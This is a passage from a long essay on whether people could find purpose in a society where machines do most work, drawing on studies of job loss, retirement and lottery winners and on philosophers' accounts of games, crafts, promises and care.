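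In the year of the closure, 120 of the displaced men died, compared with about 65 expected from the comparison group's death rate. Fifteen of them killed themselves, about four times the expected number. Deaths from heart disease and other circulatory diseases more than doubled, while cancer deaths showed no clear increase. This pattern fits stress as the cause, since stress can bring on a heart attack within months but is unlikely to cause a fatal cancer so quickly.

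Those figures come from a working paper. According to Gabriel and colleagues, mortality in the published version was 79 per cent higher in the year of the job loss and 11 per cent higher after 20 years. The 11 per cent probably covers all deaths over the 20 years, as the working paper's equivalent figure of 10 per cent does. In the working paper, 11.7 per cent of the displaced men had died within 20 years, compared with an expected 10.6 per cent, or about one extra death for every 90 men.

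American studies have had similar results. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) estimated that death rates among long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the year after they lost their jobs. Twenty years later, their annual risk of dying was still 10 to 15 per cent higher. If that increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years sooner. Repeated losses may be worse. *Layoff experience in adulthood and all-cause mortality among US adults, 1979-2022* (Yu, Kezios and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 7,234 Americans. It found about 19 extra deaths a year per 10,000 people who had been laid off once and 33 per 10,000 who had been laid off two or more times, though the margins of error were wide.

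These studies measure the effect of losing a job, not of living without one. Browning and Heinesen studied men who had worked steadily for years, and counted all those whose workplace closed, including any who soon found another job. People who grew up in a cybernetic society would have no job to lose, but the generation that lived through the change would. The Danish figures are a serious warning for that generation, because Denmark already had a strong welfare state. A slow transition in which people retrained and lost their jobs several times might be especially dangerous.

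### What a job gives besides pay

In 1981 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job has five benefits besides pay. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them status and an identity, keeps them active, and lets them share in purposes larger than their own. She called these benefits latent because they are by-products of employment, whose purpose is to earn a living. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these benefits.

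A few years later Fryer replied that the trouble was mostly money. Someone who doesn't know whether he can pay next month's rent can't plan, and so he loses control over his life. On this account, unemployed people drift because they can't afford to carry out any plan they make, not because they lack a timetable.

Fryer's theory implies that a secure income in a cybernetic society would prevent most of the harm that unemployment does now, while Jahoda's implies that people would still lose track of the days even with their rent paid.

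Creed and Macintyre tested both theories on unemployed people in Australia, as Gabriel and colleagues report. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, as Fryer would expect. But status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it, so neither theory was enough on its own. Social contact and regular activity, the other two items on Jahoda's list, did not predict it. The researchers questioned people only once, so they couldn't tell what caused what. Depressed people may well feel poorer and less useful than others who have just as little money.

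The missing effect of social contact is less surprising given that, in European surveys, unemployed people don't necessarily see less of their friends and family, and some see more of them. They do leave clubs and skip expensive outings, largely because they are short of money. They also tend to mix with other jobless people, possibly to avoid being looked down on.

Other studies confirm that money matters a great deal. In one comparison, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones, who have stronger safety nets. Savings protected only the Americans, presumably because the state already gave the Europeans similar protection. Within the United States, unemployment raises the risk of suicide less in states that pay more generous benefits. A cybernetic society with a guaranteed income would therefore avoid much of what makes unemployment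 so bad today. It would still need another source of status, structure and shared purpose, the last of which bears most directly on aimlessness.

### Retirees, willing and unwilling

Retirees lose the same latent benefits as the unemployed, yet more than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, according to surveys that Gabriel and colleagues review. Wang followed people through retirement and found that wellbeing hardly changed for about 70 per cent of them. For about 25 per cent, it fell and then recovered. For the remaining 5 per cent, it improved steadily, often because they had left a stressful or unhappy situation.

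That last result is suspiciously good. The samples included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, which excluded anyone who declined and died early. Between 20 and 30 per cent of workers say they had no real choice about retiring, because they fell ill, lost their job or had to look after somebody. Their wellbeing suffers much as it does for unemployed people. It is hard to see where they appear in Wang's figures, unless they were among the quarter who recovered or those who died early.

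People who chose to retire report better physical and mental health than those who didn't, even when researchers allow for differences in health, income and type of job. Mental health also falls much less steeply among people who leave work to follow their own interests or be with their families than among people forced out by their employer or by illness. Similarly, the wellbeing of mothers at home depends more on whether they wanted to be there than on not having a job.

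A cybernetic society could offer everyone a comfortable life without work, but it might not be able to offer many people the choice of a job. A bus driver who loved the work and lost it to a machine would be like someone who retired reluctantly, however generous the pension. The change would do less harm if it were slow enough that most drivers could finish their careers and few young people started one. Fewer people would then lose work they had chosen, though people who had never had a job might still want one.

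Few of these studies asked about purpose. A pooled analysis linked retirement to a slightly lower score on measures of purpose and similar qualities. But poorer people, and those whose jobs were physically hard and gave them little freedom, often have more purpose after they retire. Walter Wyckoff's demolition gang, who spent their days longing for the signal to stop, would probably have been among them.

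The worst finding about retirement is that it probably weakens memory and reasoning. Comparing retired and working people of the same age isn't enough to show this, because a failing memory is a reason to retire. Rohwedder and Willis instead compared countries whose pension rules encourage people to retire at different ages. A person's memory doesn't affect the national pension age, so if people lose their abilities sooner in countries where they retire earlier, retirement is a likely cause. They found a significant decline, which later researchers confirmed in the United States and Britain. It is worse for men than for women.

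A satisfaction survey wouldn't detect this decline, because people can be content while their minds get slower. The usual explanation is "use it or lose it", which implies that unpaid mental effort protects the mind as well as paid effort does. A man who left an office at 60 and started learning Spanish might stay mentally sharp longer than a colleague who did the same undemanding paperwork until 70. But the average retiree evidently doesn't do enough mentally demanding activity to make up for the lost work, and a society without jobs would have to worry about this in people of 30 as well as 60.

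### An hour or two a week

Some retirees find substitutes for work, and the best-studied is volunteering. Older people who volunteer are more satisfied with their lives, have more purpose, and stay healthier and mentally sharper than those who don't. According to Gabriel and colleagues, these benefits appear with one hour of volunteering a week, and doing more than two hours adds little.

If volunteering really causes these benefits, people need far less purposeful activity than a full-time job provides. Two hours is a twentieth of a 40-hour week, so a cybernetic society that still needed a twentieth of today's human labour could in principle give everyone two hours of work a week. In practice, much of that labour might require rare skills, such as surgery, that take more than two hours of practice a week to maintain.

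Volunteers' greater well-being is probably not all due to volunteering, since people in poor health or low spirits are less likely to volunteer. Volunteers also gain more when they feel appreciated, and they might feel less appreciated if machines would have done the job anyway, as in automatic kitchens that cook less when volunteers help. Most retired volunteers today drive someone to hospital or run a charity shop that would otherwise close, so the studies are about volunteering that somebody needs.

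Older people who have hobbies, exercise or occasionally babysit their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, although bringing up grandchildren full-time tends to lower wellbeing. Unlike work in charity shops, these activities don't depend on a shortage of labour.

A government can also create jobs. During the Depression the American Civilian Conservation Corps employed young men on environmental projects, and Aizer and colleagues found that taking part lengthened their lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. Neither their wages nor their chances of working improved in the short run, so a study that ended after a few years would have missed these gains. The Gulf states kept many of their citizens content in secure and undemanding public jobs. Whether a job still confers status when everyone knows the state invented it probably depends on whether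 the work is useful, as it was for young men who restored a forest and could later go back to see the result.

### Lottery winners who stay at work

Unlike reluctant retirees, lottery winners can choose whether to keep working. Gabriel and colleagues report that in several studies in the United States and Sweden, between 85 and 89 per cent of winners kept working after their win. Winners were more likely to stay if their job was rewarding or central to their identity, and older winners were more likely to stop.

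Some of these people couldn't have afforded to stop working. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000 in 2026 money. Invested at 3 per cent, that brings in about $12,000 a year, which is too little to replace a salary. An American study is more informative, because its winners received $7.2 million on average and most of them still kept working. But those who stayed had won $5.2 million on average. If about 85 per cent stayed, the other 15 per cent must have averaged more than $18 million to bring the overall average to $7.2 million. So people with very large wins seem to have been more inclined to leave.

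Many winners used the money to make their work more flexible. They seem to have wanted more free time without giving up their jobs. In Sweden, they often took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or cut their hours. Another study estimated that winners spend about 11 per cent of their unearned income on extra leisure over their lifetimes, by earning less than they could have.

This is good evidence that people get something from work besides money, but much weaker evidence that they would be lost without it. A woman who wins the lottery at 45 already has colleagues, skills and a routine, and her friends are at work until six. Staying in her job is easier because if she left, she would have to build a new life by herself. A cybernetic society would take away her job, but her friends would be free in the afternoon too.

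How much people would miss their jobs depends on which jobs machines take. People used to assume that machines would take the dull ones. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption for 417 occupations. Using a survey of 2.7 million workers, they scored each occupation by averaging the share of workers who were satisfied with their job and the share who thought it made the world a better place. They then compared these scores with two estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation, published in 2013 and 2023.

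On the 2013 estimates, the most exposed jobs were clearly the less satisfying and meaningful ones, as had been assumed, and exposure accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the score. On the 2023 estimates, which deal with large language models, more exposed jobs scored slightly higher, but exposure accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation. Automation now threatens satisfying and meaningful jobs about as much as dull ones. O'Neill and colleagues give teachers, therapists and senior executives as examples of the former.

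The 2023 estimates count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A therapist who can write her notes in half the time still has her job and may enjoy it more. The survey of workers also dates from 2013 to 2015, and jobs have changed since. Even so, we can no longer assume that automation would mostly free people from work they dislike. The lottery winners who most wanted to stay in their jobs were the ones who found them rewarding, and people like them would lose a good deal if automation took their work.

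### Retiring from unemployment

Choice, money and substitute activities all help to explain why retirees do better than the unemployed, but people who reach retirement age after years of unemployment show that something else matters too. Their income and daily routine hardly change when they retire. If unemployment hurts because the days are empty, retirement shouldn't make them feel any better.

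*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used a German survey that questioned the same people year after year between 1984 and 2009. People who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before, but long-term unemployed people became substantially more satisfied when they retired. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) quotes a summary that puts this rise at about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what people gain when they marry.

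Hetschko and colleagues explain this with a theory of identity from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. A person's wellbeing has two parts. One depends on what they consume and how much leisure they have. The other, *I*, depends on whether they live up to what society expects of people in their category. Society expects people of working age to have a job, but has no such expectation of people of retirement age. So

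*I*(working age, employed) > *I*(working age, not employed)

*I*(retirement age, not employed) = *I*(working age, employed).

When an unemployed man retires, his consumption and leisure stay the same, but he moves from the lower value of *I* to the higher one. An employed man who retires has the higher value before and after. He loses some income and gains some free time, which seem to cancel out on average. The theory therefore predicts both results.

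In a summary of the published version, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) add that the rise was larger for men than for women, which makes sense if society presses men harder to have a job. It was also larger among people who didn't choose to retire, so the cause can't be only that people retire when they are starting to feel better. This complicates the finding about choice, because being pushed into retirement is bad for someone who has a job and wants to keep it but seems to be good for someone who has been failing to find one.

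The researchers, writing for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work, report that satisfaction returned to its level before the last spell of unemployment. They conclude that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. Evidence on mood gives this conclusion some support. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2021) point out in *Happiness, Work, and Identity* that unemployment leaves mood mostly unaffected, whereas one would expect unemployed people's days to feel worse if they mainly missed company and a structured day.

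The conclusion is probably too strong, because retirement changes more than what society expects. A retired man no longer has to apply for jobs and be rejected, or worry about the future in the same way. In earlier work, Knabe and Rätzel found that past unemployment goes on hurting people in new jobs because they are afraid of losing them, and retirement ends that fear. The summary quoted by Marginal Revolution even suggests that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy. Relief from searching, fearing and hoping could produce much of the rise, even if other people saw them no differently. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when unemployed people passed their country's early retirement age, although their benefits and social activities didn't increase significantly. That confirms the effect but doesn't show which explanation is right.

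Which explanation is right may not matter much for a cybernetic society, since it could do away with both the expectation and the job search. Either way, some of the misery that seems to come from having nothing to do really comes from being expected to have a job and not being able to get one. But the German survey measured how people rated their lives. A man who has watched television every afternoon for six years can become more satisfied when he turns 65, because he no longer feels like a failure, and still go on watching television as aimlessly as before.

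Hetschko and colleagues found no sign that a long spell of unemployment just before retirement made people less satisfied afterwards. This also answers the objection that retirees are poor evidence because they are content only when they can look back on a career and feel they have earned a rest. Still, nearly all of these people must have worked at some point, so their satisfaction doesn't show how someone who had never worked would feel.

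### When the neighbours stop working too

A pooled analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment hurts more in countries where adults are more strongly expected to have a job. According to Hetschko and colleagues, Stutzer and Lalive compared regions within a country, using votes for cutting unemployment benefits to measure this expectation. The gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions where the expectation was weaker.

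The norm also seems to weaken when many people are out of work. In Britain, the gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs narrows when regional unemployment rises, even though jobs are then harder to find, which ought to make people feel worse. Studies in Australia, Germany and South Africa found much the same. A British study also reported that unemployment hurts people less if their partner or other adults in the household are unemployed too.

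If this continued, the stigma would disappear in a society where hardly anyone worked. The dangerous period would come before that, when machines had replaced some people but most of their neighbours still had jobs. Americans, at least, aren't close to giving up the norm. In a recent poll that Gabriel and colleagues cite, 67 per cent said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

But people's health follows a different pattern from their satisfaction. Browning and Heinesen found that job loss raised Danish men's death rates more where local unemployment was high. Being around other unemployed people may make someone less ashamed of being out of work without, for example, helping them find a new job or replace lost earnings. People who still have jobs can also feel worse when unemployment rises, perhaps because they fear they will be next. A cybernetic society with a secure income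 for everyone would remove the need for a new job, but no region with high unemployment has tested that.

Like the retired teacher who restores clocks, all of these people live in societies that other people's work keeps running. Living among people who go to work hurts the unemployed, but it also gives them something to hope for.

People who save hard, invest, and give up work decades early, often under the slogan "Financial Independence, Retire Early", may come closest to life in a cybernetic society. They can have forty or fifty years in which they don't need to earn, and they are too young for others to see them as pensioners. Gabriel and colleagues left them out of their review and call for more research on them. They would still be an imperfect sample, because anyone who can live on half a salary for fifteen years to reach a goal is unlikely to lack purpose.

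## Whether games, crafts and care can supply purpose

Someone who retires at 40 on her savings has perhaps fifty years to fill as she chooses. She might take up golf, make furniture or look after her father. But nobody needs her to play golf, shops already sell furniture, and in a cybernetic society a machine could do most of the nursing. Philosophers have paid particular attention to games like golf because these are the clearest case of people working hard at something that doesn't need doing.

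### What makes something a game

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition requires a goal, rules that forbid the most efficient way of reaching it, and a willingness to accept those rules because they make the activity possible. Thomas Hurka applies this definition to mountain climbing in his half of *Games and the Good*, a debate with Tasioulas about why games are valuable.

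A mountain climber's goal is to stand on the summit. A helicopter passenger can reach that goal too, so the goal alone doesn't make climbing a game. The rules forbid helicopters and cable cars, and the climber accepts them because she wants to climb. This last condition excludes people who would gladly take the easy way if they had one. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game. If he could afford one but still used a scythe because he enjoyed the skill, he would be playing, even though his movements would look the same.

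A necessary task can become a game once people have an easier way to do it but choose the harder one. Every job that machines took over in a cybernetic society would therefore become a possible game.

### Suits's utopia and how it ends

Suits's hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works, but starves in the winter. Suits defends him by imagining a world without winters, where technology supplies everything anyone needs. As Mitchell describes it in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Suits thinks people there would travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tired of it, and then turn to games. They would even make games of their ancestors' jobs, building houses by hand for the challenge or doing scientific research for its own sake. Suits concludes that playing games is the supreme good, since it is what people would do if they didn't have to do anything.

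The grasshopper then has a vision of this utopia falling apart. People begin to think that if their lives are "merely games", they are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others, and pass a law against the computers. Everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are vital tasks, and games again become a way to pass the time between them.

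Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) describes this as a choice between delusion and oblivion. The article is about the work of Deborah Vossen, who thinks people in Suits's utopia could live meaningful lives through being "in the zone". That might help during a game, but a player can still wonder between games why she plays. The ending is also only a story, and Mitchell is still unsure what some of the chapter means after puzzling over it a dozen times.

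Another of Suits's stories shows more clearly how games can fail. Ivan and Abdul are generals who have retired to a town whose name is French for "nothing to do". They take up sport but find its rules arbitrary, so they cheat more and more outrageously, once trying to win at chess with fast-drying glue. Eventually they decide the only game left for them is a fight to the death. Abdul has so little to live for that he idly considers suicide. Offering such people more games wouldn't help, because they already have goals and opponents but can't bring themselves to accept unnecessary restrictions.

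### Whether difficulty is worth anything

Hurka thinks playing a good game is worthwhile in itself, though not the supreme good. His main premise is that difficulty is good, and he gives two reasons for it. First, people count something as an achievement largely because it is hard. Building a successful business is a greater achievement than making one sale, and for most people tying a shoelace isn't an achievement at all. Second, he considers Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would stimulate a person's brain so that she felt she was climbing Everest. Hurka thinks a life on the machine would be worse than ideal largely because she would never actually achieve any of her goals.

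He proposes a deliberately artificial measure of achievement. Each goal a person reaches counts for one point, plus one more for every other goal she reached as a means to it. Suppose a climber crosses a glacier and hauls up supplies to set up a high camp, and fixes ropes and studies the weather to get up the final face. The camp and the face are both means to the summit. The four smallest goals count for 1 point each, the camp and the face for 3 each, and the summit for 7, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected achievements would score only 7, and the helicopter passenger scores 1. A climber who gets up the face but has to turn back just below the summit scores 10.

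This explains why chess is a better game than rock, paper, scissors, but it would also give a high score to someone who ate every meal with an elaborate system of pulleys. Hurka suggests giving little credit for repetitive steps, but that doesn't exclude the pulleys if the steps are varied enough. He also admits he is unsure why we admire the physical side of weightlifting but not of pie-eating contests. An activity's difficulty seems to impress us only if we already have another reason to care about the activity.

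In his half of *Games and the Good*, John Tasioulas argues that this other reason is play. In his abstract, he calls play, rather than achievement, the main good in games. *Games and the Good Life* objects to both views and develops a third. C. Thi Nguyen thinks that much of the value of games lies in aesthetic experience, such as the beauty of a well-judged move. Hurka (2022) agrees that games offer such experiences but doubts that they add as much value as difficult achievement does. None of these explanations requires a game to produce anything useful, so any of them could be true in a society where machines did all the useful work.

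They explain why games are worthwhile, but a worthwhile activity may not give anyone lasting aims. A round of golf takes only a few hours. But people can string games together into projects that last for decades. Some walkers in Scotland set out to climb all 282 of the country's mountains over 3,000 feet. They plan their weekends and holidays around the list for half their lives, even though they know the 3,000-foot cut-off is arbitrary.

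### Danaher's case for a life of games

In *Automation and utopia*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should welcome automation because work makes most of them miserable. Without work, they could spend their time inventing games, playing them, and exploring virtual worlds more absorbing than anything available now. Danaher also considers an alternative in which people merge with machines to stay useful. He thinks this might delay human obsolescence but would carry practical and ethical risks. In a summary of the book, he argues that there are good reasons to prefer retreating into virtual worlds, though he concedes that it looks at first like giving up.

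Nozick's experience machine doesn't count against all virtual worlds. The person on the machine falsely believes she is climbing Everest. Two people who play chess in a virtual café know the café isn't real, and one of them really does beat the other. By contrast, *Book Review* suggests that bored people in a utopia might spend a century living as Napoleon, with little or no memory of who they were before. Someone who did that would never really conquer Italy, and would be wrong about almost everything that mattered to him.

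Danaher's *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* starts from a less reassuring example, the hikikomori. These are people in Japan who withdraw from society and may stay in their rooms for years. Danaher treats them as a possible symptom of the pressure of work and, more controversially, as a possible solution to it. Withdrawing may be better than breaking down at work. But in the American time-use figures, people's wellbeing rose slightly with extra free time when they spent it with others, so a chess club is a better model for a life of games than the isolation of the hikikomori.

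Danaher doesn't think that games would replace everything. Scripter (2026) notes in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living* that Danaher also worries that AI could cut people off from moral and intellectual pursuits. He argues for games partly as something people could do if that happened.

### Bostrom's five sources of value

Nick Bostrom considers the most extreme form of the same problem, which is deep redundancy, where machines are better than people at nearly everything. The Independent reports that he has "five rings of defence" against futility, and games are only one of them.

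The first is pleasure, which Bostrom told Clearer Thinking might be the most important source of value. He said that people who sneer at it might change their minds if they could try what advanced technology would offer. *Book Review* gives the example of a walk in the woods at sunrise that brings the joy a parent felt at the birth of a first child.

The second is the texture of experience, meaning what the pleasure is about. Someone might enjoy understanding a proof or looking at a painting, and Bostrom points out that in some traditional ideas of heaven, people contemplate God's perfect goodness.

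The third is autotelic activity, which people do for its own sake. *Book Review* describes a British aristocrat who drinks tea, walks his dog and reads Jane Austen by the fire. Bostrom doubts that such pleasures wear out, and suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, might be as good as one she drank a century earlier.

The fourth is artificial purpose. A golfer adopts the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into 18 holes, and the goal itself requires her to use only a club. Without that restriction she would have no reason to play, since she could carry the ball to each hole or have a machine do it.

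The fifth is what Bostrom calls sociocultural entanglement, the reasons to act that come from people's ties to others and to a culture. One of The Independent's examples is making a gift by hand to express a particular feeling for someone.

Together, these sources might well make a good life, but not all of them prevent aimlessness. Someone could spend all day in bliss or admiring paintings without having a goal. The aristocrat has a routine but isn't working toward anything. Only artificial purpose and ties to other people give a person goals. Ties have an advantage, because other people may mind if someone drops a goal that involves them, whereas the golfer can drop hers whenever she likes.

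### Tasks that only one person can do

Bostrom uses a simple case to show how other people's wishes can create work that no machine can take over. Suppose Ana wants Ben to have what he wants, and Ben wants Ana to do a certain task herself. Ana can't hand the task to even the most capable machine, because then Ben wouldn't get what he wants. A golfer also has to do the task herself, but she sets that condition as part of her own goal, whereas Ana can't remove the condition because Ben set it.

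Promises work the same way. If Ana promises to sit with Ben the night before his operation, a machine might be better company, but it can't keep her promise for her, and only Ben can release her from it. That may be why a promise feels less artificial than a game.

*Book Review* finds some versions of this idea gimmicky. One friend could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and the second would have to climb it to cheer up the first. Both would have a purpose, but only because they had arranged it. We can tell such arrangements from ordinary wishes by asking whether the wish would exist if nobody lacked purpose. Ben would want Ana there before his operation even if she had a busy job, whereas the friend who pledges to be sad had no interest in Everest until someone needed a purpose.

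Traditions pass this test too, since people kept most of them long before anyone worried about machines. A robot choir might sing an Easter service perfectly, but that wouldn't count as the congregation going to church. *Book Review* says that nobody can build a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that an atheist might find something similar in honouring a hard-working grandmother's last request that her descendants remember her.

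Bostrom thinks that many reasons of this kind are hard to notice now, and he compares them to stars hidden by daylight. If people no longer had disasters to prevent and rent to pay, they might care more about their ancestors, or about giving their days a pleasing shape. This is possible, but he is predicting how people's attention would change, and some people might notice few such reasons even when they are free from work.

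The same reasoning gives crafts more value than Suits allows. He presents the belief that houses made by people are worth more as a delusion, and it is one if only the house matters. But Bostrom points out that a thing's aesthetic significance often depends on who made it and why. If a man's friends spend a summer building him a house, he can value the fact that they built it for him as well as the house itself. He isn't deluded if he prefers it to a better house made by a machine. The people in Suits's story go wrong when they decide that houses made by people are more valuable for everyone and ban machine-made ones.

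People would have fewer of these tasks if they came to prefer machines, as some of Spencer Greenberg's friends already do. Greenberg told Bostrom that talking to an AI would lose much of its meaning for him if the AI weren't conscious. Bostrom replied that people might get into the habit of talking to AIs and forget to ask whether they are conscious, and that some AI companions might be.

### Being wanted and being needed

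None of this fully replaces being needed. Ben wants Ana beside him, but he will have his operation whether or not she comes. A nurse matters in a different way to a patient who would otherwise go thirsty, and a society that supplied every necessity would have no such nurses.

Hurka defends games but admits that they lack the value an activity gains from producing something good. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a person who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of his work, his efforts were better in themselves than if it had been destroyed. So if two activities are equally hard but only one produces something good, that one is more valuable. Hurka thinks this is why we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Tiger Woods. People in Suits's utopia could go through the procedures of farming or medicine as a game, but if anyone could produce food or cure a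 disease by pressing a button, their work wouldn't have the value of feeding or curing anybody.

Hurka replies that a world can be better overall even if it lacks some good things. The philosopher G. E. Moore noted that the best possible world couldn't contain compassion for real pain, because nobody in it would be in pain. But even in a better world, the nurse would have lost something that golf and Ben's gratitude don't fully replace.

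Ines may not need others to rely on her very often. Older volunteers seem to get most of the benefit from an hour or two a week. A society that produced its food and medicine automatically would probably still have frightened children and lonely neighbours, and some of them would want a person they knew. A machine could have reminded Ines's forgetful neighbour to eat, but Ines had lived next door to him for years.

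### Whether the object has to be worthwhile

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks absorption in an activity isn't enough to make a life meaningful. She says, in a formula Scripter quotes, that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", provided the person can do something about or with the object. A man who happily spends his days counting the cars that pass his window meets the first condition, but he meets the second only if the cars matter for some reason. On this view, people in a cybernetic society could be busy and content without having meaningful lives.

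A golfer looks like the man at the window if the object of golf is to get a ball into a hole. Hurka would say that the real object is to play well, which is worthwhile because it is difficult. Anyone who rejects Hurka's argument can still choose something else to care about. Music, woodland and other people are no less worth caring about because of machines, so Wolf's second condition is easier to meet than it seems.

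Her third condition could cause more trouble. If machines look after a wood perfectly, a woman who loves it can't do anything *about* it, but she can still do something *with* it, such as drawing the trees or teaching her niece to recognise birdsong. According to Hammerton, Bostrom goes further and asks why it shouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good things around us, even if we add nothing to them, but he doesn't systematically defend this view against rival theories. The view is plausible as long as love includes being ready to act. A father can love children who never need rescuing, but we would doubt his love if he weren't willing to help them.

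### Games as a distraction from dependence

A harsher objection is that such games would mainly distract people from their position. If a machine could paint, compose and govern better than anyone, and was also wiser and kinder, people would have to live with being inferior to it in every way they cared about. They might have to do so alone, because their friends could be spending their time with the machine. They would invent more and more elaborate games, probably with the machine's help, to avoid thinking about having no control over their own future.

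People tolerate brilliance more easily at a distance, such as in a laboratory or on a concert stage. In the online novella *Friendship Is Optimal*, an AI that runs a virtual world makes each person a new circle of friends, who are good company but far less capable than the AI. The AI could have kept people company itself, but they would probably have found that hard to bear.

Chess suggests that people can still care about an activity when machines do it better. Computers have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and anyone with a phone can now consult a program that would easily beat the world champion. People still play, and they care about beating each other. A chess player who minds losing to a computer can take pride in something computers do badly, which would be impossible if machines were better at everything. But most people are already worse than somebody they know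 at almost everything they do, and they still sing in choirs and cook for their friends.

The objection about dependence is more serious, but it applies with or without games. A woman whose food and income come from a system she can't influence has good reason to worry, whether she spends her days playing bridge or sitting at home. Playing bridge would do harm if it kept her from demanding a say in that system. It might also help, since clubs teach people to organise, and they could use that skill outside the club.

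### People whom work has already shaped

Scripter raises a different difficulty, which he calls the accessibility problem. Some people who have built their lives around work and then lose it to machines may be unable to find meaning elsewhere, even if it is there to be found. Danaher and others argue that people can find meaning outside work, and perhaps better meaning. Scripter accepts that such meaning exists and that the link between work and meaning depends on how a society is organised, but he doesn't think this guarantees that everyone can access it.

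His explanation is that people develop their commitments over many years and can't adopt new ones at will. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning a "meaning whack", and the disappearance of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". Long-distance lorry drivers who love life on the road would suffer both if self-driving lorries suddenly replaced them. They would have little time to adapt, and they couldn't take the same job with another firm because no firm would have any drivers. A designer who lost his job might have neither the training to take up music nor any interest in it, even if music gives other people meaning. A guaranteed income would pay his rent but wouldn't change this.

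Besides losing status, people who lose their jobs may find it harder to do anything useful. Scripter cites Kim and Scheller-Wolf's argument that employment gives people the organisation and equipment they need to contribute to society. A retired engineer can't build a bridge by herself, however much free time she has.

Scripter confines his argument to the transition. He allows that people can form new identities, sometimes suddenly, and that later generations who never had jobs may have nothing to mourn. Most retirees cope well after decades at work, but drivers who lost their jobs to machines would be more like reluctant retirees, who cope less well.

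The best reply to Scripter is therefore that a gradual loss of work would give people time to look for purpose elsewhere. A 50-year-old driver who goes from five days a week to four, and a few years later to three, can find out whether he likes restoring engines or coaching football before he has to depend on it. Many Swedish lottery winners chose something similar by cutting their hours. If the jobs disappeared in three years instead of fifteen, Scripter would probably be right about many people.

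### When the stakes have to be real

A pursuit has real stakes if, when the person fails, somebody loses something that matters and nobody else makes good the loss. Skill and absorption require a real chance of failing, because a climb that nobody could fail would not test a climber's skill, but the failure doesn't need to have consequences outside the game. The baseball player Pete Rose was notorious for how much he would do to win. Yet Hurka reports that near the end of a famous World Series game in 1975, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. After his team lost, he said much the same to his own manager.

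*Book Review* doubts that sport would survive in a world with a complete understanding of the human body. If a computer could calculate from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much he would lift next year, he could lose only by missing a session. This is a problem for Bostrom's most advanced utopia, but a cybernetic society could run its farms and hospitals automatically without being able to predict a weightlifting competition, let alone a football match.

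Courage does need real danger. Bostrom mentions possible zones where utopia's protections don't apply, so that a climber who falls into a crevasse can die there. *Book Review* asks what should happen if she changes her mind at the bottom and shouts for help. Ignoring her would be cruel, but if she knows that rescuers will always come, she isn't taking the risk she went there for. A cybernetic society could keep the compromise that exists on mountains today, where rescuers try to reach a fallen climber but may not get there in time.

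Promises, traditions and friendship need stakes too, but only small ones. If Ana promises to sit with Ben the night before his operation and doesn't turn up, he will be hurt, and a machine can't undo that by taking her place. A society could guarantee everyone food, shelter and medical care without removing these stakes, which can give people a sense of purpose.

Rescue and relief need large stakes, which exist only when other people suffer misfortune. A paramedic might enjoy practising on dummies or competing in first-aid contests, but she took the job because people were dying on the roads.

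## Whether what suits some people would suit most

The walkers trying to climb all of Scotland's highest mountains chose to do so, and most Scots haven't. Nearly all the encouraging examples, from early retirees to Emperor Hirohito, are people who took to a way of life, so we can't tell from them how well it would suit everyone else.

Suppose that 15 per cent of people choose to live without necessary work, and that 90 per cent of those who do so thrive. That makes 13.5 per cent of the population. Nobody knows about the other 85 per cent, because they haven't tried it. If *u* is the share of them who would thrive, then the share of the whole population who would thrive if everyone lived this way is

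0.135 + 0.85*u*.

The total is 13.5 per cent if none of the others would thrive and 98.5 per cent if all of them would. We can't infer where it falls in that range from the success of the people who chose this life. For a majority to thrive, *u* must exceed about 43 per cent, which is less than half the success rate of the people who chose it.

To estimate *u*, we need to know why the others haven't chosen this life. A man who stays in his job because he can't afford to leave might do as well without it as any early retiree, but one who could afford to leave and dreads having nothing to do probably wouldn't. Most people can't currently afford to stop working, so we can infer little about their temperament from how few do.

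The formula also assumes that the first 15 per cent would keep thriving after everyone else joined them. They might do better because they would have more company, or worse if they had enjoyed being unusual.

### Michael's four leisure classes

In *Cybernation*, Michael tried to work out who would cope with more free time. He concentrated on the next ten or twenty years because he saw little point in speculating about a later, stable period when everyone would have leisure and security. He expected four "leisure classes" during the transition.

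The first was the unemployed, most of whom, he wrote, had little schooling and had known leisure only as a rest from labour. They would watch television, gossip and putter about the house while living on unemployment cheques, or perhaps join radical organisations to vent their anger at being made useless. Some might learn a new trade, if anyone could tell them which trades were safe from machines. Displaced clerks and other white-collar workers would later join the unemployed. Michael doubted that any of these people would think of their time as leisure, and he feared that leisure would get such a bad name that people would stop wanting it.

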